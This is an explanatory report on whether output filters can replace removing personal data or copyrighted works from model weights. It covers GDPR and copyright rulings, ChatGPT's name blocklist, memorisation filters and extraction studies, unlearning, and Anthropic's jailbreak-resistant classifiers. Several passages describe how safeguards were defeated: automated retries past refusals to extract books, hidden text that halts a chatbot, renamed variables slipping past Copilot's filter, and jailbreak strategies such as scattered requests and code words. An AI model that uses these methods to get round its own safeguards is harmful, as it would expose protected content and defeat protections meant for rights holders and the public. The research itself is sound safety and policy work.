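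In an earlier announcement, the CNIL (2025) suggested putting robust filters around a model to prevent any processing of personal data. This fits the EDPB's test only if outsiders can't access the weights. The CNIL is also working with the French cybersecurity agency and two other partners on PANAME, a set of software tools for assessing whether a model processes personal data. Without such tools, a regulator has to rely largely on the developer's own tests.

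### When a model makes something up

The best-known complaints about ChatGPT under the GDPR concern false information. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about him.

The second complaint is more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. In its complaint to the Norwegian regulator, noyb (2025) relied on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires a controller to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. The group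 asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to give accurate results about him, but did not ask for a new model.

Even thorough retraining would be a poor remedy here, because the training data presumably has no accusation of murder against Holmen to remove. A model trained without any mention of him would lose true details such as his home town but could still make up a crime. A filter on his name would stop the story, and OpenAI could argue that blocking false data amounts to erasing it. But Article 16 gives him a right to correction, and refusing to discuss him doesn't correct the data.

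Web search, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT for other reasons, may help Holmen most. It was available by the time he complained, and noyb accepted that it might make the story less likely to come back. Search gives the model something accurate to read without changing the weights or the filter, but only if accurate pages about the person exist, which is less likely for a private individual than for a politician.

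The Irish Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority in the case by June 2025. In early 2026, noyb's record still listed it as pending.

Formal enforcement has achieved little so far. In 2024 the Italian regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people properly. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been the only final decision by any European regulator about ChatGPT's launch. The court had not yet published its reasons, and the regulator could still appeal.

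Regulators have had more success with pressure. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced an opt-out from training within weeks. The Irish regulator urged Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta did so for almost a year, then resumed in May 2025 with several new safeguards, including output filtering. Both changes help people in future, but neither removes anything from existing models.

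### Is a filter the equivalent of delisting?

A developer that wants to filter a model's outputs without removing the underlying content can cite the 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, in which the CJEU let a search engine hide a link while the page stayed online. The usual reply is that a search engine only links to someone else's page, whereas a developer may hold the content in its own model's weights.

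That reply is too quick, because Google keeps a copy of a delisted page in its index, and the court did not tell it to delete that copy. The court was concerned about the profile that a search for a person's name puts together. A chatbot that answers "Who is Nora Vance?" provides such a profile more directly, and a filter stops it. The filter may protect her better than delisting would, since it can work for any question, not only those that contain her name. If a hidden copy in a search index is acceptable, it is hard to see why a copy in the weights should be worse, as long as nobody can reach either.

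The case against starts with why Costeja's notice could stay online. The newspaper had published it lawfully, and the public had an interest in finding it by other routes, such as searching for the auction. Delisting was a compromise between that interest and Costeja's. A filter that blocks Nora's number completely leaves no such route, so keeping the copy in the weights does nothing for the public's access to information. The copy stays there because removing it would cost the developer money. Cost is a legitimate consideration under the CNIL's approach, but it is separate from freedom of expression, and it weakens as retraining or unlearning gets cheaper. The CNIL warns developers that they may later have to grant requests they can now refuse.

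Google also keeps its index on its own servers, whereas some AI developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. No court has approved the search-engine equivalent, in which Google would give out its whole index, including delisted pages, and ask recipients not to look up certain names.

The analogy seems good enough to justify filtering a chatbot's outputs when its weights stay on the developer's servers and retraining would be disproportionate. It doesn't work for a model that anyone can download. It also doesn't help a developer that had no right to use the data, because the newspaper in the Costeja case had a lawful copy.

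### Copyright: is there a copy in the weights?

Copyright owners have the exclusive right to make copies, so a court has to decide whether a model's weights contain a copy of a protected work. If they do, the developer needs a licence or a legal exception, even if no user sees the work.

On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case over the lyrics of nine German songs, brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that, under the ruling, copyright law permitted neither storing the lyrics in the model's parameters nor reproducing them in its answers. The court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a form that could be reproduced. According to Hogan Lovells, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics were stored as probability values. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing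 the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could have stopped the reproduction with a good filter, but a filter would not have ended the storage.

The judgment is not final. In April 2026 the law professor Achim Förster (2026) noted that an appeal was pending.

The same court went into more detail on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won a case against Suno, a company whose model generates music. EU law lets people copy works for text and data mining, which means analysing them automatically to find patterns. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes when it collects works and converts them for training. But the court found that the exception does not cover memorisation, which leaves a lasting copy in the weights and serves no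 further analysis.

Suno argued that its weights contained only learned patterns and that GEMA had steered the model with narrow prompts. GEMA had entered each song's lyrics and title with an instruction about style, but had not specified melody, harmony or rhythm. It ran identical prompts between 4 and 176 times, depending on the song. The court found the resulting matches too long and complex to be chance, and inferred that the songs were in the model. If Suno appeals, it is likely to challenge this inference because some songs took so many attempts, although repeating a prompt doesn't give the model any information about the tune.

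In London, the picture agency Getty Images lost on the same question a week before GEMA won. Getty had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claim about the model's outputs during the trial, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. The judge disagreed. She found that the model does not store any of the works and that its weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law.

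The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich court compared Suno's model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard part of the original, and describes this as directly contradicting the London ruling. The reasoning does conflict, but the facts also differ. In Munich, GEMA showed that the models produced recognisable songs, and the court inferred from this what the models contained. The London judge looked at what training leaves in the weights. Since a model can memorise only a small part of its training data, it may well contain one famous song and no trace of most others. If so, a court should consider each work separately, because it would be wrong to say in general either that models contain copies or that they don't.

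The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, describing the question as novel and important and saying that reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. Even if Getty wins, the ruling might have little effect. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, notes that the weights enter the UK only when someone there downloads the model. Stability also offers the model as a web service that runs on servers abroad, which would presumably not infringe. The order against OpenAI is similarly limited, because it covers storage in Germany. In Suno's case, the Munich court tried to go further by holding that merely offering the model to the public was an infringement.

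The Munich court inferred from the model's outputs that its weights contained a copy of the songs. A filter that blocked those outputs would have hidden the evidence but left the copy in place. GEMA would then have needed access to the weights, or a way around the filter, to prove its case.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) could settle the matter for the whole EU but may not do so soon. In a dispute between Google and Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, a Budapest court asked it about both training and chatbot answers. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges before they rule, gave his view on 3 November 2026. He considers the training questions inadmissible because nothing shows that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles, but he discusses them in case the judges disagree (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He also advises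 that a chatbot may, in certain circumstances, infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves press articles from the web and reuses them in its answers (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Blocking the retrieval would prevent that kind of infringement, but removing articles from the model's weights would not.

### California's definition of personal information

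California has tried to answer by statute whether a model's weights can contain personal information. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". The examples include compressed or encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This rules out Hamburg's argument that the information disappears when training turns it into numbers.

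It is less clear what a developer has to do when someone asks for deletion. The definition depends on what a *system* can output, and a filter is part of the system. A developer could argue that a chatbot with a reliable filter is no longer capable of producing Nora's number, so there is nothing left to delete. But the statute also counts encrypted files, even though they are unreadable without the key. The state's regulations describe deletion as permanently erasing the information or making it impossible to link to a person, which also favours removal.

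Nora might not get that far. California's right to delete covers information that a business collected from the person, and the Act excludes much publicly available information. Her number came from three public web pages. A user would have a much stronger claim if she had typed her own number into a chatbot and the developer had then used her conversations for training.

### What the EU code of practice accepts

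The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they meet this and other duties under the Act.

In the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers agree to collect only material they can lawfully access, respect machine-readable opt-outs from website owners, and handle complaints. They also agree to use proportionate technical safeguards to prevent the model from reproducing training material in ways that infringe copyright. An opt-out therefore keeps a work out of future training data. If the model has already memorised the work, a filter is acceptable, and the chapter does not require developers to remove the work from existing weights.

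A developer could follow all of this and still lose a copyright case in Munich. Suno argued that meeting its duties under the AI Act was enough, but the court rejected this, noting that the code includes a warning that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers risks such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. It lists measures a developer can choose from, including filtering the training data, monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users. The measures have to withstand attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning, and suit the way the developer releases the model, but compliance doesn't depend on whether the model still contains the dangerous knowledge. A company that keeps its weights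 private may meet these requirements with filters and refusals. A company that publishes its weights has to rely on changes to the weights or the training data, because users can leave out its filters.

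## Can a filter stop a model from producing an exact name or text?

A filter can very reliably block an exact string of characters if every output passes through it. A long passage is harder to block because it stays recognisable after small changes that defeat an exact match. Developers' filters on names have blocked the wrong people and revealed who was on the list, and their filters on longer text have let lightly altered copies through.

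### The names blocked in ChatGPT

The simplest output filter is a blocklist of names. In late November 2024, users discovered that OpenAI apparently had one in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reported that when people asked "Who is David Mayer?", the chatbot began an answer, deleted it and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response". The chat ended whenever a user's message contained the name. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Other users soon reported it for Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

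Three of the six had complained about ChatGPT. It listed Hood, an Australian mayor, among the guilty in a bribery case, but his lawyers say he reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) suggests this may have been the first name block. ChatGPT had also accused Turley of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that did not exist. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* recounts that Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had posted about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. If OpenAI blocked his name in response, it suppressed output when he had asked for data to be deleted.

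The other names are harder to explain. Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, and nobody seems to know why Faber, a television news anchor, was on the list. Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, was not on it.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people "to protect their privacy", and later that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name. By 3 December it had lifted the block on Mayer's name but not the others. When The New York Times asked ChatGPT about the error for *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024), ChatGPT replied that it could normally mention any name. A model has no information about a filter that runs outside it unless the training data or the prompt includes that information.

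The block applied only to the ChatGPT apps. Other companies build products on OpenAI's models through its API, which lets their software send text to a model and receive the reply. Both Ars Technica and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported that the blocked names worked normally through the API. The filter was part of the ChatGPT product, not the models, so someone using another company's app could still have received the false stories about Hood and Turley.

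Turley (2024), *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, objected to the block itself, complaining that a person could vanish from the system because it had made a mistake about them, with little recourse. The filter blocked the false accusation by blocking everything about Turley, including his books. According to noyb, OpenAI described the same all-or-nothing choice in the date-of-birth case.

A filter on a name also affects everyone who has that name. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reported that one user changed his name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings, and the chatbot would not acknowledge it. One David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had payments frozen and travel plans disrupted in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI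 would not say whether his case was related to the block.

Blocked names also let outsiders interfere with a chatbot. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, added "David Mayer" in barely visible type to a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could try the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

### How users found the list

OpenAI did not publish its blocklist, but users could reconstruct part of it by typing in names and watching for the error. This was much easier than exposing a delisting on Google because users needed only one question per name, though they still had to guess which names to try. The CNIL warns against blocklists for this reason, and Scorza's case is an example if his request led to the block.

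When OpenAI called the block on Mayer a mistake but left the other five in place, it implied that those five were deliberate. Some users quoted in The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* predicted a Streisand effect, in which anyone who asks to have their name removed attracts more attention. The list as a whole certainly had that effect, although nobody seems to have measured it person by person, as Xue and colleagues did for delistings.

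A less conspicuous filter could give the same reply for a blocked person as for any private individual the chatbot has no information about. This works for an obscure person like Nora Vance, but it would look odd for a professor who appears on television every week.

It is unclear whether the blocks still exist. The latest published test appears to be from April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT about Turley and received the old error message. It got the same message when it asked whether ChatGPT was allowed to talk about him.

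A blocklist would suit Nora's phone number better than her name, because far fewer people share a number. The developer would have to anticipate different formats. A program can strip out spaces and hyphens before comparing the digits, so that "555 0187" also matches, but it needs another rule for a number written out in words. The number is short enough that the developer can list most of the likely variants.

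### Filters on memorised text

Nobody can list every variant of a longer text, or even every passage that needs protection. To stop a model from reproducing anything it has memorised, a developer has to compare its output with the whole training set.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that does this while the model is writing. Checking only the finished reply has two drawbacks. A model that is very confident in a memorised passage may produce it again on every retry, so the user never gets an answer. And if the filter rejects only complete matches, a reply that copies several lines and then drifts away from the original will pass. Their method, MemFree decoding, works token by token:

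1. The model proposes its next token.
2. The filter takes this token together with the nine before it, and checks whether the same ten tokens occur in the same order in the training data.
3. If they do, the filter sets the probability of the proposed token to zero, and the model has to continue with a different one.

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text at every token would be far too slow, so Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact way of testing whether something belongs to a set. It starts as a long row of zeros. For each ten-token sequence in the training data, several formulas convert the sequence into positions in the row, and the program changes the zeros there to ones. To check a new sequence, the program computes its positions with the same formulas. If any position still holds a zero, nobody ever added the sequence. If all of them hold ones, somebody probably did,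 though other sequences may have filled those positions by coincidence. With $m$ positions, $s$ stored sequences and $k$ formulas, the chance of a false match is about

$$\left(1 - e^{-ks/m}\right)^k$$

With ten positions per stored sequence and seven formulas, a Bloom filter wrongly matches 0.8% of the sequences it doesn't contain. It can therefore block harmless text, but it never misses a sequence it contains. Because it holds no readable text, it is safer than a plain list for storing private details. But anyone who gets a copy can test guesses against it, and could try all ten million possible seven-digit phone numbers.

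The guarantee covers only the text the developer puts in the filter. For the Pile, a public training set of about 800 gigabytes, a filter containing every ten-token sequence would take up 40.5 gigabytes. Leaving out sequences that occur only once reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes. In their experiments, Ippolito and colleagues stored only sequences that occurred at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. That filter would not have included Nora's number, which appears on only three pages.

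### One changed word in ten

Suppose a model has memorised the notice about Nora's lost dog: "Our small brown terrier slipped out of the garden on Tuesday evening and was last seen running along the canal towards the old railway bridge." For simplicity, suppose also that each word is one token. The model reproduces the first nine words exactly. The tenth, "on", would complete a ten-word match, so the filter blocks it and the model writes "last". The next nine memorised words pass, because any run of ten words ending in one of them includes the changed word. The twentieth, "canal", would complete another ten-word match, so the filter blocks it and the model writes "towpath".

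The result is "Our small brown terrier slipped out of the garden last Tuesday evening and was last seen running along the towpath towards the old railway bridge." It shares no run of ten words with the original, but 23 of its 25 words are the same, and Nora's neighbours would recognise the dog.

Blocking shorter matches would force more changes. With a six-word match, the filter would have changed four words instead of two, but it would also have blocked ordinary phrases such as "on the other side of the". Even a ten-token match would catch some stock phrases.

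Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on four GPT-Neo models, the largest with 6 billion weights, by giving them 50 tokens from the Pile and letting them write the next 50. The filter made the continuations much less similar to the originals at every model size. Some were still close copies, often because the filter had changed only about one token in ten, and many of these copies were lists of numbers. No one had instructed the models to evade the filter. When it blocked the most probable token, they produced the next most probable one, which might be a misspelling, a different punctuation mark, or "&" in place of "and".

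The researchers also counted near-copies in the output of unfiltered models. In the worst case, they found about twice as many memorised passages as they would have by counting only exact matches. They chose the cut-off for a near-copy by looking at examples, and they caution that the count may be too high or too low.

GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that completes code, has for years offered an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. When Ippolito and colleagues tested it in 2022, the filter blocked matches of roughly 150 characters. It stopped a famous function from the video game Quake, but when the prompt used French names for the variables, Copilot produced the same function with French names. In other cases, Copilot got past the filter without such prompting by changing capital letters or spacing. The filter gives programmers some protection against copying code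 by accident, but code with renamed variables may still legally count as a copy.

To catch such copies, a filter would have to judge meaning or structure, which is harder and brings different errors.

### Measuring what a model can reproduce

Researchers first measure how much memorised text a model can produce, to know how much a filter has to stop. They usually take a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long, and give the model the first half. The passage counts as extractable if the model produces the exact second half when it always picks the most probable token.

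This gives a yes or no from one attempt, but chatbots normally pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed measuring how likely the exact continuation is. If the second half consists of tokens $x_1$ to $x_{50}$, its probability is

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} \Pr(x_t \mid \text{first half}, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

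The chance of producing a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance will produce a 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts, because $0.9^{50}$ is roughly 0.5%. At 99% per token, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Researchers can calculate this without hundreds of attempts by feeding the whole passage through the model once and reading off the probability it gives each token, but this requires more access than a chatbot's users have.

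A single test can be misleading. If $p$ is 0.1%, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. When a model has millions of users, a rare output is likely to reach someone if enough of them type the right opening.

### Whole books in open models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They picked 100 books at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training, and chose the other 100 to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who had sued Meta. They tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. A passage counted as extractable if the model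 had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the second half exactly.

That threshold is stricter than it may sound, because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. To check that a model couldn't reach it by luck, the researchers tested books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, the most probable continuation had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

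Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but some had memorised a great deal of certain books, especially Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows how much of two novels lay within passages that a model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% or at least 50%.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
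|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data did not determine whether a model memorised it. Llama had memorised hardly any of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but that average hides large differences between books, since the model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

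The results also depend on how much text the model receives. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens, and nearly 80% when prompted with 800. A test with short prompts can therefore miss most of what a model has memorised, although someone who can supply 800 tokens of a book at every step already has most of it.

That objection does not apply to the last experiment. Cooper and colleagues started Llama 3.1 70B with only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output, while a program searched for the most probable continuation and supplied the chapter headings. The model reproduced nearly all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting. Few other books would be reproduced this completely, but no filter could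 prevent it, because the researchers ran the model on their own machines.

### Books from commercial models

Developers train commercial chatbots to refuse to recite copyrighted books, and some also filter outputs. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these chatbots through their APIs in August and September 2025, mostly on books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised.

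The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used simple, automated trial and error to get past the refusals. For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. If the model reproduced enough of the opening, a program repeatedly asked it to continue, without giving it any more of the book.

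The models rarely copied a book perfectly, so the researchers needed a measure that tolerated small slips but excluded chance resemblances. They joined matching stretches of text that only a few differing words separated, threw out every joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words, and calculated

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{matching words in the remaining passages}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

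Passages in the wrong order may not count, so the measure probably errs on the low side. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it gave these results:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests | Had to get past refusals first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
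| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

These are mostly the best results from each model under settings chosen for it, so they can't be used to rank the four companies' safeguards. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. Claude reproduced more than 94% of each of four books, two of them still in copyright, but most of the experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. With all four models, extraction failed at the first step for *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel, and for a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained.

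The researchers extracted the least text from GPT-4.1 because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. But it sometimes complied with a request it had refused earlier. When the researchers started afresh at each chapter, they found memorised text that the original procedure had missed.

Output filters intervened in some of the early trials. Gemini, for example, began to return empty replies with a link to a page about its safeguard against reciting copyrighted text. The researchers changed their settings until this happened less often. Any filter that judges each reply separately is vulnerable to this kind of workaround when the user can collect hundreds of replies and combine them afterwards.

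The experiment matters mainly because it tests the safeguards and provides evidence of what the weights contain. Few people would use this method to pirate a novel, because a paperback costs much less than $120. In two American lawsuits over AI training, the judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Developers can no longer assume that refusals and filters will prevent plaintiffs from obtaining such evidence.

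Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot's menu. When the 90 days ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now old, and the results don't show how well their successors are protected.

### Which text does a request cover?

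Parts of a popular book or song are scattered over thousands of web pages, so a request to block the work doesn't specify exactly which text to block. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied how a developer might turn such a request into a list of text to act on. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 50 books and 4,616 songs from the American charts.

Researchers searched one large training collection for text matching the lyrics of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". Five-word sequences found in it covered 94% of the lyrics, and 25-word sequences covered 56%. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Elsewhere, the researchers found the song in a newspaper report on a flash mob, a restaurant review, a list of pickup lines and a file of computer code. A developer who searched only for lyrics websites would miss most of these.

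Some of the matching text may be older than the work. The Weeknd's song "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, and seven-word sequences found in a text collection that predates the song covered about a fifth of its lyrics. If a developer removed everything that matched, they would also remove the poem.

Jha and colleagues then tested what difference the choice makes. For each of six models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, they wrote a request covering 50 works that the model could partly reproduce. They used search programs to find related text in the training collections, then used that text as the forget set for an unlearning method called SimNPO. They wanted each model to lose the requested lyrics and passages but keep its knowledge about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, and its ability to reproduce other works.

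With the search programs, the number of extractable passages fell by only about 21% on average for the requested works, and by 23 to 26% for works that nobody had asked to suppress. Llama 3.1 8B lost much more from the other works than from the requested ones. When the researchers gave the method the exact passages that they would later test, it removed 99% of the extractable passages from the requested works, but also 86% from the others. The models also did worse on questions about the works' contents, by 6.5 percentage points on average and by 22 for Qwen3 8B.

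A different unlearning method, UNDIAL, was far more effective with the same search results. On the three models used to compare the methods, with one set of results, UNDIAL reduced the extractable passages from the named works by 98%, while SimNPO reduced them by 11%. But UNDIAL also removed 84% of the extractable passages from other works. The request named 50 works, but the methods suppressed recitation in general, including of works in the public domain. A record company or the model's developer might not object to that side effect.

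A filter avoids part of this difficulty because it compares outputs with a reference text, so the developer needs one good copy of the lyrics rather than every page that quotes them. It also doesn't change what the model knows about other works. But someone still has to decide how much of a song a reply may contain. A filter that blocked any five words in a row from "Never Gonna Give You Up" would stop a chatbot from quoting the newspaper report on the flash mob, and one given the full lyrics of "Red Terror" could block the poem from 1910.

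## Can a filter stop the same content in other words?

A filter can usually stop reworded content, though it will miss some and wrongly block some harmless text. A filter that only compares exact text misses paraphrases and translations, so developers use a second model to judge what a request or an answer means. The best of these filters stop nearly all known attempts to get dangerous material and wrongly block few harmless requests, at least on narrow topics. They may still fail against a skilled attacker, and they do little to stop someone from working out a hidden fact from facts the filter allows.

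### How a filter scores meaning

Developers call the second model a classifier. It reads a request, an answer or both, and scores how likely the text is to contain forbidden material. The system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Because the classifier has trained on many wordings of the same content, it can give a high score to a sentence that matches nothing on a list. It could, for example, recognise a French summary of the notice about Nora Vance's dog.

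A lower threshold catches more forbidden material but also blocks more harmless text. This matters more than the percentages suggest, because few people ask for forbidden material. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests seeks blocked content, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 seek the content. The filter blocks 95 of them and misses 5, but it also blocks about 5,000 harmless requests. In general, if $b$ is the share of requests that seek blocked content, $c$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $w$ the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, then

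$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)w}$$

Here that comes to 1.9%. Cutting $w$ to 0.05% would leave about 500 wrong blocks and raise the share to 16%. If the developer instead lowered the threshold so that the filter caught 99% of the 100 requests but wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless ones, the filter would stop four more of the 100 but also block 15,000 more harmless requests.

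Each new rewording gives a person another chance to get past the filter, just as repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will extract memorised text. If every rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because rewordings of one request resemble each other. A developer can also close an account that keeps triggering the filter.

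### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detailed tests of such filters. It wanted to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company builds a filter:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a set of rules that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for instance, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
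2. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Software translates, paraphrases and disguises the examples, so that the filter learns to recognise the content in many forms.
4. The researchers train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The second updates its score at every token, so the system can cut off an answer partway through.

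Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model past its safeguards on nearly every question in a field. About 183 people actively took part, and together they spent more than 3,000 hours, by the researchers' estimate. They had to get answers to ten questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. They submitted 113 reports, and none covered all ten questions.

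The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no company could accept in a product. The researchers then ran thousands of automated attacks on an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. The filter cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The people looking for rewards had attacked only the prototype, so the usable version had been tested only with automated attacks.

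The two most successful strategies against the prototype were rephrasing a dangerous question until it looked innocent and asking for very long answers, which earned points for detail. Sharma and colleagues argue that rewording exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the filter, because the new question was no longer quite the dangerous one. Many attackers seem to have changed the wording so much that they lost what they were asking for. When the researchers gave a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% produced an answer that counted as a success, compared with 0.5% when both classifiers were in place.

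### Reading the question and answer together

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in this design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through a long, harmless text, or have the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. The classifier that checked answers had no access to the question, so the new filter checks the question and answer together.

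That took more compute, so the researchers added a first check that needs little. In the final system, a probe (a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity) scores every exchange, and only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a larger classifier. For those, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

Anthropic again paid people to attack each design, this time with eight questions. In the table, a serious attack is one that got at least half the detail on more than five of the questions.

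| Design | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, first design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four serious attacks, so finding only one could be luck. Participants in the reward programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. They found none for the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The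 programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means about 500 blocks in a million requests. If only 100 of the million sought forbidden content, as in the example above, at least 400 of those blocks would still be wrong. That is far fewer than 5,000, and most users would never notice them.

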